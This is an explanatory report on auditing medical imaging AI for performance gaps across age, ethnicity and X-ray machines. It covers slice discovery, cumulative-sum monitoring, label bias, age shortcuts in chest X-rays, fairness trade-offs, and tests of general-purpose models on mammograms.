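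A programme may also use more combinations of software versions and settings than its staff realise. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covers 498 machines, most of those used in the UK screening programme, and reports a range of image-processing versions, settings and radiation doses. It did not measure how these differences affect AI. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a dataset in which one combination of Hologic software versions produced 46% of the examinations. An AI system could perform well overall on such a dataset and still fail on a software version that is rare in it.

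### How a machine can look like an age gap

Suppose an AI system has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 23% on machine A, and a sensitivity of 66% and a false-positive rate of 5% on machine B. These figures are close to the Swiss results. On each machine, both rates are the same for younger and older women. But 60% of the younger women attend clinics with machine B, compared with 20% of the older women.

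| | Younger women | Older women |
|---|---|---|
| Share examined on machine B | 60% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 76% | 85% |
| False-positive rate | 12% | 19% |

An auditor who did not know about the machines would conclude that the system gives younger women fewer false alarms and misses more of their cancers. The same pattern would appear if the system scored younger women lower on every machine, so results by age cannot show whether age or the machine is the cause. To find out, the auditor has to compare younger and older women examined on the same machine.

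The same thing can happen with ethnicity. If a clinic with machine A serves a mostly Black neighbourhood and a clinic with machine B serves a mostly White one, Black women will have more false positives even if the system treats everyone's images alike.

In the RSNA competition data, Kundu and colleagues found that the top model's sensitivity was 47% at one site and 61% at the other. The sites shared no machines, so the data cannot show whether the machines or something else about the sites caused the difference. The sites also had different mixes of ages, so the age results from the same images may partly reflect the difference between sites. At Emory, 99.8% of the examinations came from Hologic machines, so differences between manufacturers cannot explain the higher false-positive rate in older women there, though differences between Hologic models might contribute.

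### Reviewing individual errors

Reviewing the images behind individual errors can suggest a cause that nobody had listed in advance. Medical Xpress' *Age, race impact AI performance on digital mammograms, study finds* shows a false positive from Nguyen and colleagues' study at Duke. The patient was a 59-year-old Black woman with density B and calcified blood vessels in her left breast. The AI marked only the vessels and scored them 90, which led to a case score of 96 for the whole examination. She did not develop breast cancer during two years of follow-up.

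The case shows that this system can mistake calcified vessels for a suspicious finding, and that one such mistake is enough to flag a healthy woman. It doesn't show how often the system makes this mistake, or whether such mistakes explain why older women and Black women had more false positives in the study. Researchers usually choose examples to publish for their clarity, so this one may not be typical.

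To test whether the AI wrongly flags women with calcified vessels more often than other women, reviewers would need to check both the healthy women it flagged and those it didn't, ideally without knowing which examinations it had flagged. Suppose 30% of the flagged healthy women had calcified vessels. That would point to a problem if only 10% of the unflagged healthy women had them, but not if 30% did.

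In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model for detecting pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. To measure the effect, he labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether a drain was present. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

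The model had probably learned to recognise the chest tube, which appeared in 80% of the pneumothorax images. It therefore performed worse on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis. The overall AUC did not reveal this, and a breakdown by age or sex would not have revealed it either unless treatment rates differed between those groups.

### Searching automatically for weak groups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification, in which a label such as "pneumothorax" covers distinct kinds of cases that nobody has recorded separately. Error review finds these groups only if someone notices the pattern, which is unlikely when a group is rare. Slice discovery is meant to automate the search by grouping similar images and looking for groups with many errors.

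Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, used a version of an algorithm called Domino. It works as follows:

1. A general-purpose image model converts each image into a list of numbers that describes its appearance, and a standard technique shortens the list.
2. The model under audit makes a prediction for each image.
3. The algorithm sorts the images into a chosen number of groups, here 15, so that images in the same group have similar descriptions and similar predictions.
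4. It assigns new images, which played no part in forming the groups, to the same 15 groups.
5. The auditor calculates the model's performance in each group and looks for what the images in the worst groups have in common.

In the third step, the algorithm looks for the groups that give the highest value of

Σ over images of log [ Σ over groups of P(group) × P(description | group) × P(prediction | group)^γ ]

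The auditor chooses γ. A higher value gives the predictions more influence on the grouping, and at zero the grouping depends only on appearance.

On chest X-rays, the method consistently found groups in which the model's accuracy was below 60%, compared with around 90% for most groups. Splitting the same images by recorded characteristics such as age and sex revealed no group with accuracy that low. The groups the method found did not match age, sex or ethnicity well, so these characteristics probably weren't the main source of the errors.

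A group can also have low accuracy because of how the algorithm forms groups. In a set of skin images, Bissoto and colleagues found a group of 721 harmless lesions and 17 malignant ones with an accuracy of 5%. The algorithm weighted the model's predictions heavily, so it may have collected lesions that the model called malignant. The same could happen with mammograms. Only 8% of the examinations flagged at Emory had cancer, so a group of those examinations would have an accuracy of 8% even without a hidden weakness. An audit of mammograms should therefore search the cancers and the cancer-free examinations separately and group them mainly by appearance.

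Chance differences are a bigger danger with cancers because there are so few of them. If the 1,368 Emory cancers were divided at random into 15 equal groups of about 91, the highest and lowest sensitivities would typically differ by about 16 percentage points. That is larger than the real gap between cancers with and without calcifications. People are also good at finding something that a handful of images have in common, so they can easily come up with a convincing explanation for a meaningless group.

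The safest check is to choose the worst group in one half of the data and test only that group in the other half. This avoids the multiple-testing problem but makes the estimate less precise. With half of the Emory data, an average group would have 46 cancers, and the interval for its sensitivity would be about ±13 points. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) adds that the search should not use the model's training data, because a model makes few errors on images it has learned from. The Emory patch model, for example, recognised 98% of abnormal patches in its training data and 93% in the test set.

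Automatic search can also miss real failures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simpler method, k-means clustering, which groups images by the audited model's internal representation of them. It worked well on the chest X-rays, where 84% of the images in the cluster with few errors showed a drain, compared with 17% in the cluster with many. It failed on a set of bone X-rays, where the clusters barely separated images with metal implants (AUC 0.98) from those with degenerative joint disease (AUC 0.76).

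Clustering may be especially likely to miss failures caused by differences between machines. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that a model's internal representation often suppresses the image irregularities that cause it to fail, so clustering cannot detect them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that recorded characteristics also often don't match the failures that matter in practice. A programme should therefore use both automatic search and planned comparisons, including a comparison between machines.

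Bissoto and colleagues tested their method on chest X-rays and skin lesions, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested theirs on chest and bone X-rays. It is still unclear whether slice discovery would find useful groups in screening mammograms. The tumour often occupies a tiny part of the image, so groups based on a description of the whole image might reflect breast shape or density rather than the cancer.

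### Monitoring with a cumulative-sum chart

A system that passes an audit can get worse later, when a clinic buys a new machine or the women attending change. Larsen and colleagues note that developers also update commercial systems regularly. The cumulative-sum chart described earlier can detect a small but lasting drop that would be easy to overlook in any single batch of results. Kundu and colleagues used this formula for falls in sensitivity:

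Sᵢ = min(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + mᵢ − μ + k)

Here mᵢ is the sensitivity in batch i, μ is the usual sensitivity, and k is an allowance for small dips. The total S starts at zero and falls when sensitivity is more than k below its usual level. Otherwise it rises, but never above zero, so a long run of good results cannot hide a later decline. The chart raises an alarm when S falls below −h, and Kundu and colleagues set h at four times the standard deviation of the batch results.

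Suppose the usual sensitivity is 68%, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points and the allowance is 2. The alarm limit is then −12.

| Batch | Sensitivity | Sensitivity − 68 + 2 | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | +3 | 0 |
| 2 | 65% | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 68% | +2 | 0 |
| 4 | 62% | −4 | −4 |
| 5 | 61% | −5 | −9 |
| 6 | 62% | −4 | −13 (alarm) |

No single batch is more than three standard deviations below the usual level, so a rule based on that limit would have missed the decline. The cumulative chart detects it in the third low batch.

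The allowance controls the balance between fast detection and false alarms. Kundu and colleagues set it at 6 percentage points for their simulated influx of women over 80. It is unclear why that chart raised its alarm so quickly, since the sensitivities they report suggest the influx should have lowered the average by only about 4 points, less than the allowance.

The main practical obstacle is the small number of cancers. A standard deviation of 3 points requires about 240 cancers per batch. At the rate the Emory hospitals found them, one batch would take about 17 months for women of all ages and more than ten years for women under 50. Smaller batches could be completed sooner, but their results would vary more, so the alarm limit would have to be wider.

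The share of women flagged is available immediately. If a system normally flags 6.3% of women, the standard deviation in batches of 1,000 is about 0.8 points. With an allowance of 1 point, a jump from 6.3% to 10.9%, which is the gap between the two Hologic models in England, would typically trigger an alarm in the first batch. Real data vary more than this example assumes. Kelly and colleagues saw marked variation from week to week in London and suggest monitoring over periods of different lengths.

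One chart for all women can still hide a failure in a small group. Women under 50 had 13% of the cancers in the Emory audit. If sensitivity fell by 15 points in that group and stayed the same in everyone else, overall sensitivity would fall by 2 points. That equals the allowance in the example above, so the chart would not tend to move towards an alarm. A separate chart for each age group and machine would avoid this but would produce more false alarms. Even then, each chart would compare the system only with its own past, so a gap present on the first day would never set it off.

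## Testing explanations for an age gap

An audit can show that an AI system performs worse in younger women without showing why. The remedy depends on the cause. More training images, for example, will do little for a tumour that dense tissue hides completely. Researchers have tested several explanations on breast MRI, CT scans and chest X-rays. Poor labels and the use of age itself appear to contribute to some of the gaps they found. But none of these experiments used screening mammograms, so for mammography they only suggest what to test.

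### Five explanations and their predictions

| Explanation | Why younger women would get worse results | What an auditor should see if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Harder images | Dense tissue hides more tumours | Human readers miss the same cancers, and the gap shrinks among women with equally dense breasts |
| Different tumours | Their tumours differ in size, shape or speed of growth | The gap shrinks among women with similar tumours |
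| Too few training cases | The model learned from few cancers in younger women | The gap shrinks as the developer adds such cases |
| Poorer labels | The "correct" answers contain more mistakes for younger women | The gap changes when experts relabel the images |
| Age as a shortcut | The model recognises a young breast and lowers its score | The gap shrinks when the developer removes information about age from the model |

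Several explanations for an age gap can be true at once, and some predict the same result. Human readers at the British site also missed a larger share of younger women's cancers, which fits both harder images and faster-growing tumours. Existing screening records are rarely enough to tell these explanations apart. Researchers can learn more by training several versions of a model and changing one factor each time.

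A model trained on poor labels can learn their mistakes, and an audit that uses such labels can measure the wrong thing. For instance, the "positive" Emory images that Kundu and colleagues used often showed no cancer.

### Tumour outlines on breast MRI

The most direct experiments on an age gap in breast imaging come from the Technical University of Denmark. They use MAMA-MIA, a public set of MRI scans from 1,506 women treated for breast cancer in the United States. The AI's task is segmentation, which means marking every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) that belongs to the tumour. Each scan comes with two tumour outlines, one from a standard segmentation program and one from a panel of 16 experts.

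The Dice score measures how well two outlines agree:

Dice = 2 × (voxels in both outlines) ÷ (voxels in the first + voxels in the second)

The Dice score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If an expert marks 1,000 voxels, the AI marks 800, and 720 are in both, the score is (2 × 720) ÷ (1,000 + 800) = 0.80.

Parikh, Das and Feragen (*Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?*, 2025) first compared the automatic outlines with the expert ones. The average Dice score was 0.81 in women under 40 and 0.86 in women over 55. About 21% of the younger women and 29% of the older women had outlines in the best quarter. Age explained only about 1% of the variation in scores, so it is a very weak predictor of the quality of a woman's outline.

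The scans came from four older research collections, which could have created the gap if they differed in both patient age and image quality. After Parikh and colleagues adjusted for collection, the age effect remained, although its size varied from one collection to another. Pooling the collections also hid a difference between ethnic groups. The largest difference in the share of high-scoring outlines was 3 percentage points in the pooled data but 10 points within one collection.

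### Changing one ingredient at a time

In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025), the same team trained new models on data from 349 women in each age group. The table gives average Dice scores, and the gap is the difference between the oldest and youngest groups. Every row except the second uses expert outlines as the correct answers.

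| Experiment | Up to 40 | 40 to 55 | 55 and over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on expert labels | 0.730 | 0.733 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Score the same model against automatic labels | 0.694 | 0.710 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Swap the younger women's best labels for automatic ones | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.774 | 0.042 |
| Swap the older women's best labels for automatic ones | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.057 |
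| Balance easy and hard cases | 0.732 | 0.731 | 0.768 | 0.036 |
| Train on automatic labels | 0.680 | 0.713 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

The gap of 0.040 appeared even though every age group had the same number of women, so unequal numbers did not cause it. The model may still have had too little data on younger women. If their tumours vary more than older women's, the model may need more than 349 examples to learn them equally well. Training on 100, 200 and then 349 younger women would show whether the model's performance on this group was still improving at 349.

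Scoring the same model against automatic labels instead of expert labels made the gap 40% larger. Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler" effect. The model loses points whenever it correctly disagrees with a faulty label, and the automatic labels were worse for younger women. The study's published figures imply that 54% of the youngest group and 62% of the oldest had a score above 0.8 against expert labels. Against automatic labels, the shares were 47% and 57%. Biased labels can also hide a gap, because a model that has learned the labels' mistakes will appear to be right.

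Training on automatic labels reduced performance more. The youngest group's average score fell by 0.051 and the oldest group's by 0.025, which widened the gap to 0.066. This is the study's best evidence that poor labels can cause part of an age gap. It also suggests that developers who use one model's output to train the next could widen such gaps.

The label-swapping tests are much weaker. They replaced only labels in the best category, where two experts had rated the automatic outline as good and its Dice score was at least 0.80. The old and new labels were so similar that a small effect would be little evidence of how much harm bad labels can do.

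Swapping the older women's labels widened the gap to 0.057, about as much as changing the labels used for scoring did, yet Parikh and colleagues say the swap had no meaningful effect. The gap grew because the older women's scores improved, the opposite of what worse labels should cause. Retraining a model may move the gap by almost 0.02 by chance. If so, the drop from 0.040 to 0.036 after balancing easy and hard cases is too small to show whether balancing helped. The biased-ruler result avoids this problem because it comes from scoring the same model twice.

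### Are younger women's cases harder to learn?

Parikh and colleagues conclude by elimination that younger women's cases are intrinsically harder to learn, since equal numbers, different labels and a balanced mix of difficulty all failed to remove the gap. This is plausible, but it depends on how well those tests ruled out the alternatives.

To test the effect of difficulty, Parikh and colleagues graded each case partly by how well the automatic outline had done, then gave every age group 143 easy and 206 hard cases. Splitting cases into two categories cannot make the hard ones equally hard. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the younger women's hard cases could still be more difficult than the older women's.

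The expert labels are not fully independent of the automatic outlines either. Garrucho, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *The MAMA-MIA Challenge*, explain that the experts started from those outlines and corrected them where necessary, so any mistakes they left in place became part of the expert labels. This probably helps to explain why the automatic outlines scored 0.81 to 0.86 against the expert ones, while the newly trained models scored only 0.73 to 0.77. If more mistakes survived in younger women's scans, even the gap of 0.040 comes partly from the labels used to measure it.

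Small tumour size can be ruled out as the cause of the gap with more confidence. Small tumours usually get lower Dice scores because an error at the edge affects a larger share of their volume. If an outline misses the outermost layer of voxels on a cube-shaped tumour, the score is 0.68 for a cube 10 voxels wide and 0.84 for one 20 voxels wide. But the youngest group's tumours were on average 66% larger than the oldest group's, so size should have given the younger women higher scores. Their tumours varied more in volume, however, so a few very large ones may have raised the average. Comparing women with tumours of the same size would show whether the gap remains.

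Tumours in younger and older women may still differ in other ways. Parikh and colleagues suggest that cancers that appear on MRI as scattered bright areas without a clear edge may be more common in younger women. They found no significant age difference in two simple measures of tumour shape, roundness and elongation. When they plotted the model's internal representation of the scans, the age groups overlapped almost completely. The plot therefore doesn't support the idea that younger women's cases form a distinct type, though a two-dimensional plot can easily miss a subtle difference.

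The middle group also fits poorly with the paper's explanation. Results for women aged 40 to 55 were almost the same as for women up to 40, and only the oldest group stood out. Something that changes around menopause might produce this pattern, but a cause that affects only very young women, such as rare aggressive cancers, would not.

The gap of 0.040 in Dice scores is uncertain. With 349 women in each group and the published spread of scores, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.07. A gap in Dice scores also doesn't necessarily mean a gap in sensitivity, since a model can find a tumour but outline it poorly.

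A larger competition found no systematic difference in performance by age, breast density or menopausal status. Garrucho and colleagues made the same American scans available for training, then had 21 teams test their models on scans from 516 women in Spain, Poland and Lithuania. The models scored lowest on small tumours, and their performance also varied with tumour type.

The European test found no age gap, but only about 45 of its 516 women were under 40. The interval for a comparison with women in their sixties would be about ±0.07, so the test could easily have missed a gap of 0.04. However, the European experts did not start from the automatic outlines used in the American data. If a larger European test also found no gap, faulty American labels would become a more likely explanation for the original gap.

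### Too few cases, or too few of the right kind

There is little evidence from mammography on how the number of training cases affects performance, and none of it concerns age. Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography*, trained a model to grade breast density on images from 33 clinical sites. They measured its agreement with radiologists using kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Across the four categories of X-ray machine, kappa fell as the category's share of the data fell, from 0.66 for the most common to 0.55 for the rarest.

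The results by race did not follow the same order. Hispanic women supplied 3.7% of the data and had a kappa of 0.57, while Asian women supplied 1.8% and had 0.63. A shortage of examples may have contributed to the differences between machines, but it cannot fully explain the differences between groups of women.

A test on CT scans of the pancreas does include age. In *BenchX*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 12 tumour-detection models on 85,355 scans and reported that performance was weakest in the youngest patients. Their most detailed age results come from an American collection of 5,102 scans. The table shows results for VSmTrans, the model they judged best and most balanced on that collection. The share of scans with a tumour is calculated from the published results.

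| Age | Scans with a tumour | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 40 | 20% | 62% | 15% | 0.56 |
| 41 to 60 | 43% | 76% | 21% | 0.74 |
| 61 to 80 | 86% | 81% | 21% | 0.88 |

F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, so it rises when more patients have a tumour. If 86% of the scans from the youngest group in the table had shown a tumour, the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would have given an F1 of 0.75 instead of 0.56. Prevalence therefore accounts for more than half of the F1 gap between the youngest and oldest groups. The sensitivity gap, 62% compared with 81%, does not depend on prevalence.

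The headline result for patients aged 20 or under is far less secure, and there is too little evidence to draw any conclusion about children. Chen and colleagues write that top-performing models "completely fail" in this group, but the published percentages are consistent with just two tumours in 24 scans. Eight models found both tumours, one found one and three found neither.

The sensitivity gap may not have the same cause in every model. If scores were normally distributed, VSmTrans's scores for scans with and without tumours would be about 1.3 standard deviations apart at ages 21 to 40 and 1.7 at ages 61 to 80, so it distinguished them less well in younger patients. For another model, nnU-Net, the separation would be about 1.4 in both groups. Its sensitivity was still lower in younger patients (52% compared with 76%), but it gave them fewer false alarms. A different threshold could remove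 most of nnU-Net's gap but not all of VSmTrans's.

Chen and colleagues suggest that younger patients' smaller organs make tumours harder to see. The way they counted detections may have added to the problem, because a scan counted as positive only if the model marked more than a fixed number of voxels, which is less likely when the tumour is small.

They also tried adding training data, using an image generator to create artificial tumours for patients of different ages and sexes, and retrained a model called MedNeXt with them. Sensitivity rose from 42% to 60% at ages 21 to 40 and from 54% to 87% at 61 to 80, so the gap more than doubled, from 12 to 26 points. The model also flagged more healthy patients (about 14% instead of 2% in the older group), so part of the gain probably came from marking more scans as suspicious.

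### Age as a shortcut in chest X-rays

A shortcut is a pattern that helps a model guess the right answer without examining the disease itself. Age can work this way because many diseases are more common in older people. Suppose 10% of younger patients and 40% of older patients have a disease, and an X-ray shows a sign that is four times as common in ill people as in healthy ones. The sign multiplies the odds of disease by four:

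- younger patient: odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, a probability of 31%
- older patient: odds of 4 to 6 become 16 to 6, a probability of 73%

With a threshold of 50%, a model that can recognise age from the image may flag an older patient and pass a younger one whose X-ray shows the same sign. Its probabilities are correct on average, but it will miss more disease in younger people.

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found errors that fit this account. They trained models on three American datasets, separately and combined, with 707,626 images in total, and measured how often each model labelled ill patients as healthy. The rate was highest in patients under 20 in the Boston data and in the combined data, and at ages 20 to 40 in the Stanford data. In the third dataset it was highest in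 patients over 80, but that figure comes from very few images, and the hospital admits only patients with illnesses that its researchers are studying.

In most comparisons, the groups whose illnesses the models missed most often also had the fewest healthy people wrongly labelled as ill. If younger patients' X-rays were simply harder to read, both kinds of error should have been more common. Instead, the models were more likely to label people in these groups healthy. An age shortcut could also explain younger women's lower mammography scores at Emory, but so could anything else that lowers all of their scores, such as a difference in X-ray machines.

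Label errors could also explain the chest X-ray results. Software extracted the diagnoses from doctors' written reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that nobody had checked its accuracy in each group. If doctors miss a disease more often in some patients, a model trained on their reports will learn to miss it too, and an audit based on those reports will count those misses as correct.

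Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested the shortcut more directly. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. In each, they froze the part that turns an image into a list of numbers, then trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's age group from those numbers. The better the classifier did, the more information about age the model contained.

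Age gaps in the rate of missed disease reached 30 percentage points. Models that contained more information about age tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for the task of recognising a healthy X-ray. The correlation alone cannot prove that the models used this information, but Yang and colleagues also trained models with methods that correct for group differences. One method penalises a model if another network can predict the patient's group from the model's internal representation. When detecting an enlarged heart, ordinary models had a 20-point gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, which the corrected models could close with little loss of AUC.

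The corrections did not reliably carry over to other hospitals, and a buyer cannot know in advance whether a particular one will. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic. In five of them, the models with the smallest gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was only weakly positive. One of the clearest successes was the age gap for fluid around the lungs, where the gap in Boston predicted the gap elsewhere almost perfectly (correlation 0.98).

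When a model moves to a new hospital, its error rates can change by different amounts for different groups. In one example, a model trained at Stanford called ill women and ill men healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which created a gap of about 3 points. On average, choosing the model that contained the least information about patients' characteristics gave smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital.

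More recent general-purpose models also show age gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examines a model trained on X-rays together with text. Among ill women, the share it wrongly classified as healthy differed by around 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. There is much less evidence about children. People under 20 supplied only 2.4% of the images in Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' combined data.

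A model can be right to use age. Yang and colleagues argue in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), an earlier version of their study, that if a characteristic truly affects the risk of a disease, a model's reliance on it should match the size of that effect. Age does affect the risk of breast cancer, so a lower score for a 45-year-old than for a 70-year-old with a similar image may be an accurate estimate of her risk. But the lower score still makes the system less sensitive for the 45-year-olds who have cancer. When Yang and colleagues chose models with smaller gaps in missed disease, the accuracy of predicted probabilities tended to differ more between age groups.

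### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Likely cause | Remedy it supports | Remedy likely to disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| Harder images | Ultrasound or MRI for the women affected | More mammograms of the same kind for training |
| Different tumours | More training cases of the tumours the system misses | More cases from younger women regardless of tumour type |
| Too few training cases | More cancers from younger women, ideally from several programmes | A new threshold |
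| Poorer labels | Fresh labels from experts who cannot see the automatic ones | More cases with the same faulty labels |
| Age as a shortcut | A separate threshold, or training that removes information about age | Ultrasound or MRI as a substitute for correcting the scores |

A programme should check the test labels first, because every other comparison depends on them. This means confirming cancers from biopsies and registers, with the same follow-up at every age. The programme can then compare the AI's scores for women with and without cancer in each age group. A separate threshold for younger women could close most of the gap only if their scores are lower by about the same amount whether or not they have cancer.

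Experienced radiologists can help separate the remaining causes. If they can see the cancers that the AI missed, as they usually could on images from the Philips machines in the Swiss study, more or better training data may help. If they cannot see them even when they know where to look, no amount of training on mammograms is likely to be enough.

Unlike the other remedies, ultrasound and MRI add information that the mammogram lacks, so they could also help women whose cancers human readers miss. But they require more appointments and probably cause more false alarms, so they are a poor choice if better labels or a new threshold could fix the problem. Age would also be a crude way to choose who gets them. If dense tissue is the cause, a 65-year-old woman with very dense breasts has a stronger case for an extra scan than a 45-year-old with fatty ones.

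### How equal results can leave women worse off

A developer can close a gap by improving results for the worse-served group or by worsening them for the better-served one, and measuring only the gap doesn't show which happened.

In the earlier invented example, separate thresholds gave both age groups a false-positive rate of 12%, but sensitivity was 76% in older women and only 62% in younger women. Suppose a rule requires both error rates to be equal across the two groups. If the developer cannot improve the system for younger women, the only way to comply without giving either group more false positives is to make the system miss more cancers in older women.

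The developer could do this by ignoring the mammograms of 22% of older women, chosen at random, and flagging 12% of those women by lot. The false-positive rate would stay at 12%, while sensitivity would fall to

78% × 76% + 22% × 12% ≈ 62%

Sensitivity and specificity would then be equal in both groups. The system would miss 14 more cancers for every 100 older women with cancer, and would find no more cancers in younger women. No programme would knowingly do this, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that exact equality can require this kind of randomisation, and question whether it is ethical to worsen one group's results for the sake of equality. Training a model with a penalty for unequal results can also worsen one group's results without anyone having chosen to do so.

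The MAMA-MIA competition shows how a scoring rule can reward a model for performing equally badly across groups. In a second task, teams had to predict from an MRI scan whether chemotherapy before surgery would eliminate the tumour. Fairness between groups counted for half of the final score. The winning model identified only 1% of the women whose tumours disappeared, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its sensitivity and specificity) was 0.496, no better than chance. Its performance differed little between groups because it predicted that the tumour would remain in almost every woman. The model with the highest balanced accuracy, 0.558, came 13th out of 15 because its error rates differed more between groups.

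A gap can also widen without any group doing worse. In the CT study, retraining the model with artificial tumours raised sensitivity at every age but widened the gap between younger and older patients. Judging the retrained model by the gap alone would have meant rejecting it and leaving sensitivity for younger patients at 42% instead of 60%. The wider gap is not a good reason to reject the model, though there could be good reasons, such as the extra false positives.

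Accepting some loss in one age group may be fair if it helps another. For example, if a programme can afford only a fixed number of extra ultrasound scans, it may be fair to move some from older to younger women, who would benefit, even if a few older women lose out. To distinguish such a trade from a loss that helps no one, an audit of any correction needs to report sensitivity and false positives for each age group before and after the change, alongside the size of the gap.

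## Applying subgroup audits to general-purpose models

General-purpose models such as ChatGPT answer open-ended requests, from reading an X-ray to drafting a cover letter. Much of the method for auditing mammography AI still works for them. Auditors can report results by group, choose the measures in advance, give confidence intervals and check the labels. But most requests have no equivalent of a biopsy result to check the answer against, no single decision threshold and no record of the age or ethnicity of the people involved.

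### The audit step by step

| Step | Mammography AI | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Define the groups | Screening records give age and often density | The developer may know nothing about the user |
| Choose the measure | Sensitivity and false-positive rate | Each task needs its own measure |
| Set the reference standard | Biopsies, registers and follow-up | A diagnosis for some tasks, expert judgement for most |
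| Fix the threshold | One score with one cut-off | Usually no score, and answers change with the wording |
| Collect enough cases | Cancers are rare | Invented questions are cheap, but real ones with known outcomes are scarce |
| Look for hidden failures | Error review and slice discovery | The same methods, with requests in place of images |
| Monitor | New machines and software versions | New models, sometimes within weeks |

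Auditors of general-purpose models have even more measures to choose from, so choosing them in advance is especially important. The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* found studies that measured bias with accuracy scores, probability indices and percentages of people represented, and gaps in such different units can't be ranked. In one of the studies, GPT-3.5-turbo predicted a death rate of 56.5% for White patients and 62.3% for Black patients. Auditors would need the actual death rates to tell whether the predictions were wrong for either group.

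### Three meanings of "subgroup"

In mammography, the audit groups results by the woman in the image. A chatbot request can involve several people. For example, a woman of 45 might write in Polish to ask about her 78-year-old father's chest pain. An audit could classify her request by:

- the person described, who is 78
- the person asking, who is 45
- the language or dialect, which is Polish

If an audit finds that a chatbot "does worse for older people", readers need to know whether that means older patients or older users. The errors may also have different causes. The model might underestimate the father's risk because of his age, give the daughter a simpler answer because of something it has inferred about her, or misunderstand a Polish expression for a symptom.

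*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "first-person fairness" towards the user from "third-person fairness" towards people whom an AI system ranks or assesses. The paper studies users because people may use chatbots more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's. A doctor's question about a patient is a third-person case, so evidence about users doesn't establish whether the model treats patients fairly.

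There is less evidence about language and dialect. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* acknowledges that its study mainly covers English and includes only text, so it cannot show how the models respond to a speaker's accent. An auditor can translate test questions, but the translation may lose medical information. Clinicians who speak both languages would need to check that the two versions describe the same problem.

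### Mammograms and chest X-rays

An audit of a general-purpose model is most like an audit of mammography AI when the model interprets medical images, because the patient has a recorded age and often a confirmed diagnosis. But studies of general-purpose models on mammograms have mostly measured overall performance.

*From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (Ardakani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) compared four general-purpose models with three radiologists on images from 179 women. On ordinary mammograms, the models' AUCs for cancer were between 0.66 and 0.73, compared with 0.81 to 0.88 for the radiologists. The models' AUCs rose to between 0.76 and 0.87 when they also received an outline of the suspicious area, which a person must already have found.

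The outlines also changed how readily the models recommended a biopsy. The table shows results for three of the models, scored against two expert radiologists' assessments.

| Model | Needed a biopsy: flagged without outline | Flagged with outline | Needed no biopsy: flagged without outline | Flagged with outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 69% | 91% | 37% | 61% |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 72% | 100% | 35% | 99% |
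| Sonnet-4.6 | 87% | 99% | 71% | 75% |

When given outlines, Gemini recommended a biopsy for 214 of the 215 breasts. Adding the outlines had much the same effect as lowering a decision threshold almost to zero, although nobody had set a threshold. An audit of such a model therefore applies only to the combination of instructions and inputs tested. If a clinic supplied outlines more often for older women, it could create an age gap that the audit had not found.

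Ardakani and colleagues did not compare cancer detection by age or density. Only 19 of the 215 breasts in their data were density D, the densest category, so an estimate for that group would have been very uncertain. Even if all 19 had contained cancer, the confidence interval for a sensitivity of 73% would have been about ±20 percentage points. The models also can't yet reliably sort women into density groups for an audit. The best model result matched the reference grade for 57% of breasts, while the radiologists matched it for 37% to 68%.

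Alarifi, Aloufi and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation*, tested one model on 100 Saudi examinations that had led to a biopsy, 61 of which showed cancer. ChatGPT flagged 58 of the 61 cancers (95% sensitivity) but also flagged 35 of the 39 examinations without cancer. Radiologists had a sensitivity of 82% and flagged 17 of the 39 examinations without cancer. The model named the correct breast for only 37 of the 61 cancers, which is not clearly better than chance (interval 48% to 73%).

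Alarifi and colleagues write that sensitivity fell in dense breasts but give no figures by density. The model missed only three cancers, too few to show much about which women's cancers it tends to miss. A system that flags almost everyone will have similar sensitivity in every group, whether or not it can recognise cancer.

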